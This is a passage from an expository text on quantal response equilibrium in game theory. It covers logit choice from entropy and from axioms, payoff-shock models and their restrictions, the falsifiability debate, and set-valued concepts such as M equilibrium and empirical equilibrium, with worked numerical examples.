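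The probabilities must sum to one, so give that constraint a multiplier η. The condition for a maximum is

πⱼ − (1/λ)(ln pⱼ + 1) − η = 0,

and solving it gives pⱼ = exp(λπⱼ) · exp(−1 − λη). The second factor is the same for every action, and choosing it so that the probabilities sum to one produces the logit formula again. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games* explains why the solution behaves so well: *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) notes that entropy is strictly concave, which rules out a second maximum, and that its slope becomes infinite as any probability approaches zero. The first sliver of probability on even a terrible action is therefore always worth its cost.

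With payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 1, the logit probabilities give an expected payoff of 2.58 and an entropy of 0.83, which sum to 3.41. The sum is lower if the player always chooses the best action (3 + 0 = 3) or chooses each action with equal probability (2 + 1.10 = 3.10).

Both axioms can be explained directly, without the formula. For rank order, if the player chose a worse action more often than a better one, swapping the two probabilities would raise the expected payoff, as with the habit rule, and leave entropy unchanged, so the original probabilities did not maximize the player's objective. Equal probabilities don't maximize it either, because a tiny shift toward the better action raises the expected payoff while barely reducing entropy.

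For responsiveness, let p be the best choice at payoffs π, and p′ the best choice at payoffs π′. At π, p does better than p′; at π′, p′ does better than p. Adding these two inequalities cancels the entropy terms and leaves

Σⱼ (p′ⱼ − pⱼ)(π′ⱼ − πⱼ) > 0.

If only one payoff has risen, all the other terms are zero, and that action's probability must have risen too.

The two accounts match in more than their choice probabilities. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, calculates the average shock on the chosen action. With mean-zero Gumbel shocks and λ = 1, it is −ln Pⱼ when the player chooses action j. Averaged over all choices, it equals the entropy. In the example, the player in the shock model gets an average payoff of 2.58, and the shocks on the chosen actions average 0.83. Kang concludes that observed choices cannot distinguish the two models. A good logit fit therefore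 does not show whether subjects randomise or respond to private shocks.

Tatarenko and Etesami give another definition of a QRE, as a Nash equilibrium of a modified game in which each player's payoff includes the entropy term. Under this definition, players in a logit QRE best respond to payoffs that reward some randomness.

### Logit from axioms about games

Gumbel shocks and entropy are both convenient assumptions, which leaves open why noise should take either form. Sandomirskiy and colleagues derive logit without assuming a response function. They place their axioms on the solution concept, a rule that assigns to every finite game a nonempty set of mixed-strategy profiles as its predictions. Nash equilibrium is one such rule, and logit QRE with a given λ is another.

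Their first axiom, expectation-monotonicity, requires that in every predicted profile, an action with a higher expected payoff is at least as likely as one with a lower expected payoff. The second, bracketing, concerns composite games, in which the players play two unrelated games at once and receive the sum of the payoffs. If p is a prediction for one game and q for the other, then playing p and q independently must be a prediction for the composite game. The third, anonymity, requires that renaming the players changes the predictions only by the same renaming.

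By the theorem, any solution concept that satisfies these three axioms predicts only Nash equilibria, or only logit QRE with a single λ ≥ 0 for all games and players, though it may leave out some of these equilibria. Without anonymity, each player can have a different λ, and some players can best respond exactly while others are noisy.

The proof starts from a test game in which one player chooses between a payoff of x and a payoff of 0, and nobody else has a choice. Suppose first that the player never makes a mistake when x is 1. Then nobody makes a mistake in any game. Suppose, for example, that a player in some game sometimes chooses an action that is worse than another by 0.1. Combine eleven copies of that game with the test game. Making the mistake in all eleven copies and choosing correctly in the test game has positive probability. Avoiding the mistake in every copy and choosing wrongly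 in the test game has probability zero, even though it pays 0.1 more in total. This contradicts expectation-monotonicity, so the predictions must be Nash equilibria.

Now suppose the player sometimes does make a mistake in the test game. Similar arguments with many copies show that every action in every game has positive probability and that equally good actions are equally likely. Let rₓ be the probability of choosing x over 0, and combine the test games with stakes x, y and x + y. Winning the first two stakes and missing the third pays x + y, and so does missing the first two and winning the third. These two plans must be equally likely:

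rₓ · r_y · (1 − r_(x+y)) = (1 − rₓ) · (1 − r_y) · r_(x+y).

Let f(x) be ln[rₓ/(1 − rₓ)], the log odds of choosing correctly. The equation then becomes f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). Expectation-monotonicity implies that f never decreases, and the only nondecreasing solutions are straight lines through the origin, f(x) = λx, which give the logit rule for two actions.

To extend the result to any game, we add a test game with stake x − y, where x and y are the expected payoffs of two actions b and c. Choosing b and taking 0 pays the same as choosing c and taking the stake, so these two combinations have equal probability. The probability of b is therefore exp(λ(x − y)) times that of c.

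A regular response function other than logit fails this test. Suppose a player picks the better of two actions with probability 0.75, 0.85 or 0.90 when it pays 1, 2 or 3 more, respectively. When the three games are combined, the plan that takes the better action in the first two games and the worse one in the third has probability 0.064, while the reverse plan has probability 0.034, even though both pay 3. The player satisfies rank-order within each small game but violates equal treatment of equal payoffs in the combined game.

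Expectation-monotonicity is the weak form of rank-order that lets actions with unequal expected payoffs have equal probability. Exact best response and uniform choice both satisfy it, which is why the theorem allows Nash equilibrium and λ = 0. Rank-order restricts a response function at every payoff vector, while expectation-monotonicity restricts only the profiles predicted for actual games and does not assume that choice depends on expected payoffs alone. Responsiveness follows from the theorem whenever λ is positive, so Sandomirskiy and colleagues do not assume it separately.

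They also explain why Luce's axiom would not have worked instead. The axiom holds when expected payoffs are fixed, but in a game, adding an action for one player can change how the other player behaves, which changes the expected payoffs of the first player's old actions. In their example, two actions are equally likely, but adding a third makes them unequally likely, even under logit.

This argument depends mostly on bracketing. A 2019 experiment by Bland supports it, since most subjects treated the parts of a composite game separately even when doing so cost them money. Sandomirskiy and colleagues defend it mainly as a convenience for the analyst, who can then model one game without describing everything else in the players' lives. But the theorem also implies that λ is the same in every game, and McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber rejected that in a 2000 experiment. The theorem is a good reason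 to choose logit over other regular response functions when a model has to cover many games, but it is weaker evidence that people's mistakes follow the logit formula.

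## Which other kinds of noise satisfy the axioms

Responsiveness holds for almost any payoff shocks, including those that don't produce the logit formula, as long as their distribution stays the same when payoffs change. Rank-order requires more, usually some symmetry between the actions. Without a restriction of that kind, a QRE can fit any behaviour in a game.

### The general payoff-shock model

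As before, the player adds a shock εⱼ to each expected payoff πⱼ and takes the action with the highest total. The shocks no longer have to be independent Gumbel draws. They can have any joint density with mean zero, so one action's shock may vary more than another's, and the shocks to similar actions may move together. Different players' shocks remain independent. The player chooses action j with probability

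Pⱼ(π) = Pr(πⱼ + εⱼ ≥ πₖ + εₖ for every k).

A QRE whose response functions come from shocks in this way is a structural QRE. McKelvey and Palfrey's original theory had this form.

The zero-mean condition excludes rules that simply favour one action by a fixed bonus. For example, the habit rule gives action 1 a bonus of 1 before applying logit, which is equivalent to giving the first shock a mean 1 higher than the others.

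Shocks have full support if their density is positive at every possible combination of shocks. Full support implies interiority because, whatever the payoffs, a large enough shock to action j leads to its being chosen, and such shocks have positive probability. It also implies responsiveness. If πⱼ rises by a small amount η, action j is still chosen wherever it was before, and it is now also chosen wherever its total had fallen short of the highest by less than η. Full support gives these additional cases positive probability, so Pⱼ rises. Continuity holds because a small change in payoffs affects the choice only when two totals are nearly equal, which is unlikely when the shocks have a density.

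With bounded shocks, interiority and responsiveness hold only in their weak forms. For example, the linear rule for matching pennies comes from shocks where the shock to Down minus the shock to Up is uniform between −4 and 4. These shocks can't reverse a lead larger than 4, so the rule violates the strict forms once one action leads by 4 in expected payoff.

Responsiveness also depends on the noise distribution staying fixed as payoffs change, an assumption Haile and colleagues call invariance. The peaked rule violated responsiveness because its noise grew faster than the payoff difference.

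The same fixed shocks also restrict the cross-effects between actions. Raising the payoff of action k can never make the player choose action j more often, because it improves only k's total. Melo and colleagues explain that the choice probabilities are the slopes of a single function, the average value of the winning total. A tiny increase in πⱼ raises the winning total by the same amount if j is the winner and has no effect otherwise, so the average rises at the rate Pⱼ. Differentiating this function with respect to πⱼ and then πₖ gives the same result as the reverse order, so the cross-effects are symmetric, as they are in logit.

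### Exchangeable shocks and rank-order

Shocks are exchangeable if relabeling the actions doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a common distribution are exchangeable, and so are correlated normal shocks with equal means, variances and covariances. Goeree and colleagues proved that exchangeable shocks with full support satisfy all four axioms.

Only rank-order remains to be proved. Suppose πⱼ > πₖ, and take any set of shocks at which the player chooses the worse action, k. Since k has the lower payoff, its shock must be larger than j's. Now swap the two shocks. The total of action j becomes πⱼ + εₖ, which is higher than πₖ + εₖ, the total at which the player chose k. Action k now has a smaller shock and the other totals have not changed, so the player chooses j.

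Swapping the shocks of j and k therefore turns every set of shocks at which k wins into one at which j wins, and by exchangeability the two are equally likely. So Pⱼ is at least as large as Pₖ. It is strictly larger because j wins both before and after the swap when the two shocks are nearly equal and the other actions have low shocks, and full support gives these cases positive probability.

For example, suppose three actions have payoffs 1, 2 and 3, and we assign them the shocks −1.5, 0 and 1.5 in one of the six possible orders, chosen by rolling a fair die.

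| Shocks to actions 1, 2, 3 | Totals | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5, 0, 1.5 | −0.5, 2, 4.5 | action 3 |
| −1.5, 1.5, 0 | −0.5, 3.5, 3 | action 2 |
| 0, −1.5, 1.5 | 1, 0.5, 4.5 | action 3 |
| 0, 1.5, −1.5 | 1, 3.5, 1.5 | action 2 |
| 1.5, −1.5, 0 | 2.5, 0.5, 3 | action 3 |
| 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 2.5, 2, 1.5 | action 1 |

The player chooses actions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which are in the same order as their payoffs. Action 1 wins only in the last row. Swapping the first two shocks in that row gives the fourth row, where action 2 wins.

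### Shocks with unequal variances

Exchangeability is sufficient for rank-order but not necessary. Suppose there are two actions with independent normal shocks of mean zero and variances 10 and 0.01. These shocks are not exchangeable, because one varies far more than the other. But the choice depends only on the difference between them, which is also normal with mean zero and has variance 10.01. The player chooses action 1 with probability

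P₁ = Φ((π₁ − π₂)/√10.01),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This exceeds 1/2 exactly when π₁ exceeds π₂. With payoffs of 1 and 2, the player chooses the better action with probability 0.62. Any two shocks satisfy rank-order in this way if they have full support and each is equally likely to be the larger.

The result can fail with three actions. Let the payoffs be 1, 2 and 3, and let the independent normal shocks have variances 10, 0.01 and 0.01. The totals for actions 2 and 3 are almost always close to 2 and 3, so action 2 almost never has the highest total. Action 1 has the highest total if its shock exceeds about 2, which happens with probability 0.26. The player therefore chooses the three actions with probabilities of about 0.26, 0 and 0.74. Action 2 has a higher payoff than action 1, and the player would usually choose it if only those two were available, but almost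 never chooses it when action 3 is also available.

This could easily happen outside the model. Someone offered a choice of 2 dollars, 3 dollars or a complicated gamble worth 1 dollar on average might misjudge the gamble and take it, but would hardly ever take the 2 dollars.

In their example, Goeree and colleagues give actions 1 and 3 probabilities of about 1/2 each, which is correct only in the limit as the first variance grows without bound. They then raise the second variance to 10 and suggest that some value of the first variance between 10 and 100 would exactly reverse the ranking. The table shows the probabilities for several sets of variances.

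| Variances of the three shocks | Action paying 1 | Action paying 2 | Action paying 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| 10,000, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| 10, 10, 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 100, 10, 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 400, 100, 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

With variances of 10, 10 and 0.01, rank-order holds. When the first variance reaches 100, the player chooses the worst action most often, but still chooses action 3 more often than action 2, as they do at every first variance between 10 and 100. Larger shocks can reverse the order completely, as in the last row, where the standard deviations of the first two shocks are 20 and 10 and neighbouring payoffs differ by only 1. So a complete reversal needs noise much larger than the payoff differences, but the simpler failure in the first row needs only one action that is much harder to judge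 than the others.

### Fitting any behaviour

With few enough restrictions on the shocks, a QRE can violate rank-order in any way. Haile and colleagues proved that for any finite game, and any profile in which every action has positive probability, some shocks with mean zero make that profile a QRE. This remains true if a player's shocks must be independent across actions or must all have the same distribution, but not if both conditions are imposed.

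Ordinary matching pennies shows how the proof works. Suppose Row plays Up 90 percent of the time and Column plays Left 20 percent of the time. Up then has an expected payoff of −0.6 and Down 0.6, so Row usually chooses the worse action, which cannot happen in a regular QRE.

Independent shocks can explain Row's behaviour. Let H be the payoff gap of 1.2, and let α be a number between H and 2H, here 2. Up's shock is α with the observed probability q = 0.9 and −qα/(1 − q) = −18 otherwise, so its mean is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 18 = 0. Down's shock is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, though any size below α − H = 0.8 would work.

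With probability 0.9, Up's total is 1.4, which is higher than Down's total of either 1.1 or 0.1. With probability 0.1, Up's total is −18.6, which is lower than Down's. Row therefore chooses Up with probability 0.9, as observed.

The same method works for Column. Left gives Column a payoff of −0.8 and Right gives 0.8. Left's shock is 2 with probability 0.2 and −0.5 with probability 0.8, while Right's is 0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability. Column prefers Left exactly when Left's shock is 2, so Column plays Left 20 percent of the time. Each player's behaviour is a quantal response to the other's, so the profile is an equilibrium.

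This method works despite the fixed-point condition. Once we have observed how both players behave, the expected payoffs are fixed numbers, and we can choose each player's shocks separately to match that player's choices.

If the shocks must instead have identical distributions, the construction makes them depend on each other. Let Down's shock be uniform between −10 and 10. Let Up's shock be 2 higher than Down's, or 18 lower if adding 2 would take it above 10. Up's shock is then also uniform between −10 and 10. It is 2 higher with probability 0.9, which is enough to overcome the gap of 1.2, so Row again chooses Up with probability 0.9.

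With more than two actions, we can choose independent shocks that settle one action at a time. To get probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, we give action 1 very large shocks that are positive half the time and negative otherwise, so that the player chooses it exactly when its shock is positive. We give action 2 smaller shocks, still large enough to decide between it and action 3, that are positive with probability 0.6. The player then chooses action 2 with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and action 3 with the remaining probability of 0.2.

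Shocks that take only two values have no density, but Haile and colleagues showed that mixtures of normal distributions can match the same probabilities exactly. Those mixtures have full support, so their response functions are interior and responsive. In a single game, then, responsiveness alone rules out nothing, and the restriction has to come from the rank-order axiom.

### What the result means for QRE

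Haile and colleagues point out that a good fit in one game is uninformative unless the researcher has restricted the shocks beforehand. The theorem does not show that QRE is wrong, and they say explicitly that they are not criticising the concept.

Goeree and colleagues reply that the problem also arises outside games. A similar choice of shocks would explain why a subject picks the dimmer of two lights 90 percent of the time. People would respond by rejecting such strange shocks rather than abandoning statistical models of perception.

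Their remedy is to require exchangeable shocks or to impose the four axioms directly. Exchangeability excludes both constructions for Row. In the first, Up and Down have shocks of very different sizes. In the second, Up has the larger shock nine times out of ten, but with exchangeable shocks each action would have the larger shock half the time. Most researchers assume independent and identically distributed shocks, which are exchangeable, whereas the theorem drops either independence or identical distributions.

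These restrictions seem reasonable for a laboratory game with abstract labels, where the experimenter has no reason to expect larger errors about Up than about Down. They are harder to defend when one action is more complicated than another or two actions are similar. Nested logit, which groups similar options, violates exchangeability by design. Haile and colleagues also note that rank-order can hold without exchangeability, and responsiveness without invariance, but that it is not obvious which weaker conditions on the shocks would be sufficient.

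In *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and colleagues later proposed a set-valued approach. It also addresses the worry about falsifiability and the objection that QRE predictions depend on the functional form a researcher picks.

### Response functions that fixed shocks cannot produce

Imposing the axioms directly also allows response functions that no fixed distribution of added shocks can generate. The most useful is Luce's power rule, which applies to positive payoffs:

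Pⱼ = πⱼʳ / Σₖ πₖʳ, with r > 0.

The ratio rule in the congestion game is the case r = 1. Raising an action's payoff raises its share of the total, so the rule satisfies responsiveness. An action with a higher payoff than another also has a larger share, so the rule satisfies rank-order. To allow negative payoffs, we can replace πʳ with any positive, smooth function of π whose slope is always positive. The exponential function gives logit.

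The power rule violates the symmetry of cross-effects. With r = 1 and payoffs of 1 and 2, a small rise in action 2's payoff lowers action 1's probability at a rate of 0.11 per unit, while a small rise in action 1's payoff lowers action 2's probability at a rate of 0.22. Fixed additive shocks would make these rates equal.

The power rule can come from multiplicative noise, however. Suppose the player multiplies each πⱼʳ by a positive random factor and chooses the action with the highest product. The logarithm of the product is r ln πⱼ plus a shock, and if the shock has a Gumbel distribution, applying the logit formula to r ln πⱼ gives the power rule. Errors are then proportional to the payoffs. With r = 1, the player chooses the better action with probability 2/3 whether the payoffs are 1 and 2 dollars or 100 and 200 dollars. Logit with a λ of 1 per dollar gives a probability of 0.73 in the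 first case and nearly 1 in the second.

Some evidence supports proportional errors. Goeree and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Laury and Holt in which payoffs ranged from several dollars to several hundred. Choices did not become less variable as the stakes rose, and the power rule fitted them better than additive shocks did.

Goeree and colleagues' other example is more artificial. With three actions, let each action have the weight

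wⱼ = exp(πⱼ) / (1 + the sum of the squares of the other two payoffs),

and let the player choose in proportion to the weights. Under this rule, improving one action can make the player choose another one more often.

| Payoffs of actions 1, 2, 3 | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | 0.724 | 0.178 | 0.098 |
| 1, 0, −0.5 | 0.744 | 0.152 | 0.104 |

Only action 3's payoff has risen, and the player chooses it more often, as responsiveness requires. But the player also chooses action 1 more often and action 2 less often. Fixed additive shocks cannot produce this change, because raising action 3's total of payoff plus shock cannot give action 1 the highest total if it did not have it before.

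To check the axioms, compare two weights:

w₁/w₂ = [exp(π₁)(1 + π₁² + π₃²)] / [exp(π₂)(1 + π₂² + π₃²)].

The numerator and denominator are the same function, exp(x)(1 + x² + π₃²), evaluated at π₁ and π₂. Its slope is exp(x)((1 + x)² + π₃²), which is positive except when x = −1 and π₃ = 0. The function is therefore strictly increasing, so the action with the higher payoff has the larger weight, and raising π₁ raises w₁ relative to w₂. The same argument works for every other pair. The derivative form of responsiveness fails at isolated points, for example for action 1 when the three payoffs are −1, 0 and 0, but the version without derivatives always holds.

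Haile and colleagues object that Goeree and colleagues' contrast depends on invariance. Goeree and colleagues hold the shock distribution fixed as payoffs change but put no similar restriction on regular response functions. If the distribution could change with the payoffs, a researcher could use the theorem to choose new shocks for each payoff vector and so reproduce either rule.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't make the unrestricted shock model more useful. Choosing shocks separately for every payoff vector adds nothing to a list of the choice probabilities. The power rule is a better case for letting noise vary with payoffs because it specifies in advance how the noise must grow.

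### A difference within a single game

Goeree and colleagues left open whether the two approaches also differ in a single game. They do not differ if every player has at most two actions. Only the difference between a player's shocks then matters, and scaling exchangeable shocks up or down can give the better action any probability between 1/2 and 1. Choosing a scale for each player separately produces every equilibrium that the axioms allow.

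Velez and Brown showed that the answer changes with three actions. No exchangeable shocks can produce their frequencies of 3, 35 and 62 percent for three actions whose payoffs rise by 0.01 and then by 0.02, even though these frequencies satisfy rank-order.

To see why, take any three different shock values, low, middle and high. Exchangeability makes all six ways of assigning them to the actions equally likely. Action 2 can beat action 3 only if it has the larger shock, which leaves three assignments:

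- Action 2 has the high shock, and action 3 has the middle one. Action 2 wins only if high minus middle exceeds 0.02.
- Action 2 has the middle shock, and action 1 has the high one. Action 2 wins only if high minus middle is below 0.01.
- Action 2 has the high shock, and action 1 has the middle one.

The first two conditions contradict each other, so action 2 is chosen in at most two of the six assignments. Its probability is therefore at most 1/3, whatever the size of the shocks, so 35 percent is too high.

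Velez and Brown extended this limit to every fixed shock distribution that satisfies rank-order at all payoffs, exchangeable or not. *Empirical Equilibrium* shows that regular response functions have no such limit, since in any single game they can produce every profile that satisfies rank-order and gives each action positive probability. One way to produce these profiles is with models that penalize players for choosing precisely, as the entropy penalty does. Choice frequencies of 3, 35 and 62 percent in an experiment would therefore be evidence against fixed shocks that always respect rank-order, but not against the axioms.

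## What the axioms predict in a single game

Regular response functions can take infinitely many forms, but it is easy to check whether any of them could have produced the behaviour observed in a particular game. Take a profile σ that gives every action positive probability, and let πⱼ(σ) be the expected payoff of a player's action j under that profile. Then σ is a regular QRE for some response functions exactly when, for every player and every pair of that player's actions j and k,

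σⱼ > σₖ if and only if πⱼ(σ) > πₖ(σ).

Each player's actions must have the same ranking by probability as by expected payoff, with ties in one matching ties in the other. *Empirical Equilibrium* and *M Equilibrium* contain proofs of this result, though the one in *M Equilibrium* has an exception for some profiles with tied payoffs.

The rank-order axiom implies that a player chooses an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff. Together with continuity, it also implies that actions with equal expected payoffs are chosen equally often. Proving the converse requires finding, for every profile ranked this way, a regular response function that makes it an equilibrium.

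### Building a response function to fit

Velez and Brown's proof replaces the entropy penalty with a more flexible one, which the game theorist van Damme called a control cost. A player chooses probabilities pⱼ to maximise

Σⱼ pⱼπⱼ − Σⱼ f(pⱼ),

where the cost f(p) is infinite at p = 0 and falls ever less steeply as p rises. Making an action very unlikely is therefore expensive. At the maximum, the player cannot gain by moving a little probability from one action to another, so πⱼ − f′(pⱼ) is the same for every action.

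To fit a given profile, we choose the slope of f at each observed probability so that the slopes differ by the same amounts as the payoffs. As an example, we use the frequencies of 3, 35 and 62 percent that no exchangeable shocks could produce, and set the lowest payoff to zero.

| Probability | Expected payoff | Slope of f | Payoff minus slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.35 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
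| 0.62 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.04 |

The slope can follow straight lines between these points and reach zero at p = 1. Below p = 0.03 it can equal −0.0012/p, which makes the cost infinite at zero. The slope then increases as p goes from 0 to 1, so f is convex and the observed choice is the player's only best choice. If the player had chosen a worse action more often than a better one, the slope would have to decrease somewhere and the method would fail.

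The resulting response function satisfies rank-order because a higher payoff goes with a higher slope, and so with a higher probability. It also satisfies responsiveness. If πⱼ alone rose and pⱼ did not, πⱼ − f′(pⱼ) would rise, and the same difference would have to rise equally for every other action. Since the other actions' payoffs are unchanged, their slopes and probabilities would have to fall, and the probabilities would sum to less than one, which is impossible. The corners where the straight lines meet make the function continuous but not everywhere differentiable, and rounding them gives the stricter version of the axioms.

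We can repeat this for each player separately, as Haile and colleagues did with unrestricted shocks. Control costs, however, can fit only ranked profiles.

### Why responsiveness adds nothing here

Responsiveness compares a player's choices at two payoff vectors, but a single game has only one vector per player. As Friedman and Mauersberger point out, the axiom restricts the shape of each response function but not the set of equilibria that the functions can jointly produce.

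The peaked rule violates responsiveness, but this can't be detected from the congestion game alone. In the rule's equilibrium, each player chooses location 1 with probability of about 0.77, and logit has the same equilibrium when λ is about 3.1. In a single game, therefore, only the rank-order axiom restricts the predictions.

### How much the ranking rules out

If the other players' behaviour is fixed and a player's K actions all have different expected payoffs, the rank-order axiom allows only one of the K! possible rankings of the action probabilities, the one that matches the ranking of the payoffs. Each ranking covers an equal share of the possible probability vectors, so the axiom permits 1/2 of them with two actions, 1/6 with three and 1/24 with four.

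In a game, changing one player's probabilities also changes the others' payoffs. However the others play, though, a player with K actions can use only 1/K! of the possible probability vectors, apart from ties, so at most 1/K! of all profiles can be regular QRE. The player with the most actions gives the tightest limit. *M Equilibrium* shows that this limit holds in almost every game. With three players and three actions each, for example, the limit is 1/6.

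The share is often smaller. In the congestion game, location 1 is better whatever the other player does, so the regular QRE are the profiles in which both players choose it more than half the time. They cover a quarter of the square of possible profiles. Goeree and Louis also analyse a game of chicken, in which each player wants to choose the opposite of what the other chooses:

| | Left | Right |
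|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0 | 6, 1 |
| **Down** | 1, 10 | 2, 2 |

Up is better for Row when p is below 4/5, and Left is better for Column when q is below 8/9. Matching these conditions with the ranking of the probabilities leaves three rectangles:

- Row favours Up and Column favours Left, with q between 1/2 and 8/9 and p between 1/2 and 4/5.
- Row favours Up and Column favours Right, with q above 8/9 and p below 1/2.
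- Row favours Down and Column favours Left, with q below 1/2 and p above 4/5.

Row cannot favour Down while Column favours Right, because Down is better for Row only if Column plays Left more than 4/5 of the time. The three rectangles cover 27 percent of the square, so the axioms rule out most of it. The restriction is still loose, since players who chose their probabilities at random would satisfy it about a quarter of the time.

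### Theories that predict a set

Because the whole set is easy to find, some economists treat it as the prediction. In rank-dependent choice equilibrium, players have correct beliefs and their choice probabilities follow the ranking of their expected payoffs, so the modeler does not need to specify a response function. Economists can usually solve for a QRE only numerically, and Goeree and colleagues present the set-valued approach partly as a remedy for this. Finding the rectangles above required only linear inequalities.

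M equilibrium also relaxes the assumption of correct beliefs. The 2018 version of *M Equilibrium* quotes a behavioural economist who liked "the Q and the R but not the E". When experimenters ask subjects what they expect others to do, the answers differ between subjects and are usually wrong. Goeree and Louis therefore impose two weaker conditions. A player's probabilities must follow the ranking of expected payoffs under that player's own beliefs, and those beliefs must rank the actions as the opponents' true probabilities do. They call the second condition consequential unbiasedness. It allows beliefs to be wrong as long as correcting them would not change the player's ranking of the actions.

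Relaxing the restriction on beliefs in this way hardly changes the predicted choices. If a player's beliefs rank the actions correctly, choices that follow the believed ranking also follow the true one. Apart from ties and boundary cases, the predicted choices are the regular QRE. The predicted beliefs can vary far more. In the first rectangle of the chicken game, Row may hold any belief about p below 4/5, and Column any belief about q below 8/9. These beliefs cover 71 percent of the square, while the choices they support cover 12 percent.

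Goeree and Louis tested the theory with two three-action games that had the same payoff differences between actions but different payoff levels. The games therefore had the same unique Nash equilibrium, the same logit QRE and the same four M equilibria. Most of the behaviour in the first game fitted one of the four, but average choices in the second fell outside all of them. When they sorted the stated beliefs into clusters, the choices associated with most clusters lay in or near the matching set. They concluded that subjects were playing different M equilibria, whose average need not belong to any of them. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher can respond to a failure on average by looking for subgroups that fit. A further game gave clearer support for dropping logit, because one of the sets that described subjects' behaviour contained no logit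 QRE at any λ.

*S Equilibrium* (2023) criticises M equilibrium for predicting sets of choices that can be unrealistically large even in simple games, and for requiring beliefs to rank even the inferior actions correctly. In one of the paper's examples, only a single belief meets this requirement, although the most common choice was the best one given the beliefs people reported.

Velez and Brown use ranked behaviour to decide which Nash equilibria are believable. An empirical equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that ranked behaviour can come arbitrarily close to. They prove that empirical equilibria are also the limits of regular QRE as the response functions approach exact maximisation.

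In one example, two partners, Underdog and Top Dog, divide a pie of 40 units by bidding 10, 15 or 20. The higher bidder takes the pie and pays the bid to the other. Top Dog wins ties, and the pie shrinks to 20 if Underdog wins. Underdog never does better by bidding more than 10, and many refinements of Nash equilibrium exclude such bids, which leaves only the equilibrium where both bid 10. But if Top Dog bids 15, Underdog gets 15 from bidding either 10 or 15. Top Dog is willing to bid 15 as long as Underdog does so at least a third of the time, so there is a range of other Nash equilibria. Because 10 is never worse for Underdog than 15, rank-order requires Underdog to bid 10 at least as often as 15, which limits bids of 15 to half the time. The empirical equilibria therefore include those where Underdog bids 15 with a probability between 1/3 and 1/2, and exclude the one where both bid 20.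 In some sessions of a related experiment, Top Dog bid 15 and Underdog sometimes matched it.

In almost all games, however, every Nash equilibrium is an empirical equilibrium, so the concept excludes none of them. It is useful mainly for auctions, voting rules and similar designed games, whose payoffs contain many exact ties.

Testing the rank-order axiom usually requires good estimates of expected payoffs, and so a lot of data on how the other players choose. These estimates aren't needed when one action is never worse than another, whatever the others do, because the axiom then requires the player to choose the first action at least as often as the second. *Empirical Equilibrium* reports violations of this requirement in second-price auctions and in experiments with another mechanism where honesty is always a best reply. It also reports strong support in several experiments for a looser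 pattern, in which people tend to choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often.

### Ranked behaviour that payoff shocks cannot reach

In Velez and Brown's three-action example, fixed payoff shocks that always satisfy rank-order cannot raise the probability of the middle action above 1/3. They proved that such shocks also rule out some ranked behaviour for any number of players, provided that at least one player has three or more actions.

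In their example, action 2's expected payoff is 0.01 higher than action 1's and 0.02 lower than action 3's. Let s be the probability of action 2, and let r be the ratio of that probability to action 1's. The payoff gap between actions 2 and 3 is twice as large, so under logit the ratio of action 3's probability to action 2's is r². The three probabilities are therefore s/r, s and sr², and they sum to 1. Since r is at least 1, 1/r + r² is at least 2, so s is at most 1/3.

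The general proof needs neither logit nor exchangeable shocks. When all three payoffs are equal, each action has probability 1/3. Introducing the payoff differences makes action 2 win some choices from action 1 and lose others to action 3. We can compare the gain with the loss by looking at two other payoff vectors:

1. Suppose actions 2 and 3 both lead action 1 by 0.01. They are tied, so they take equal amounts from action 1. Action 2's gain in the original case is no larger than this amount, because there it faces a stronger action 3.
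2. Suppose only action 3 is better, by 0.02. It now takes at least as much from action 1 as it did with a lead of 0.01. Actions 1 and 2 are tied, so it takes the same amount from action 2, and this equals action 2's loss in the original case.

The gain is therefore no larger than the loss, and the probability of action 2 cannot rise above 1/3. The proof compares different payoff vectors under the same shock distribution, so it does not apply to regular response functions in general.

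Velez and Brown also found a game with a Nash equilibrium that ranked behaviour can approach but these structural models cannot. No such model reaches any point in some neighbourhood of that equilibrium, so moving closer to Nash behaviour doesn't remove the problem.

### When players share a response function

Responsiveness gains force in a single game if different players have the same response function, because each player then supplies a point on it. Friedman and Mauersberger study this case under the name symmetric QRE, which adds three axioms to the regular four:

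- Player symmetry: players with the same number of actions have the same response function, once their actions have been suitably matched.
- Translation invariance: adding the same constant to all of a player's expected payoffs changes nothing.
- Label independence: only the payoffs of actions matter, not their names.

In one example, the first player has expected payoffs of 3 and 1, and the second has 5 and 2. If the first player chooses the better action 80 percent of the time and the second 70 percent, this is a regular QRE because both favour the better action, but it is not symmetric. Adding 1 to both of the first player's payoffs gives 4 and 2 and changes no probabilities. Raising the 4 to 5 then gives the same payoffs as the second player's, and by responsiveness the first player would now choose the better action more than 80 percent of the time. In a symmetric QRE, the second player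 would have to do the same, but chooses it only 70 percent of the time.

Player symmetry and responsiveness would not have been enough, because responsiveness applies only when one payoff rises while the other stays the same, and going directly from 3 and 1 to 5 and 2 raises both. Label independence plays a similar role when one player's better action corresponds to the other's worse one.

The general theorem covers games with any number of players who have two actions each. A player's stakes are the size of the difference between the expected payoffs of the two actions, and a player's extremeness is the probability of the more frequent action. A profile is a symmetric QRE exactly when it is a regular QRE and ranking the players by stakes gives the same order as ranking them by extremeness. The example is not a symmetric QRE because the player with stakes of 3 has an extremeness of 0.7, while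 the player with stakes of 2 has an extremeness of 0.8.

The axioms imply that the rankings match, by the argument just given. Conversely, if the rankings match, we can plot each player's extremeness against their stakes and draw a smooth rising curve that starts at 1/2 when the stakes are zero and passes through all the points. That curve gives a single response function for all the players.

### Precision and equal noise

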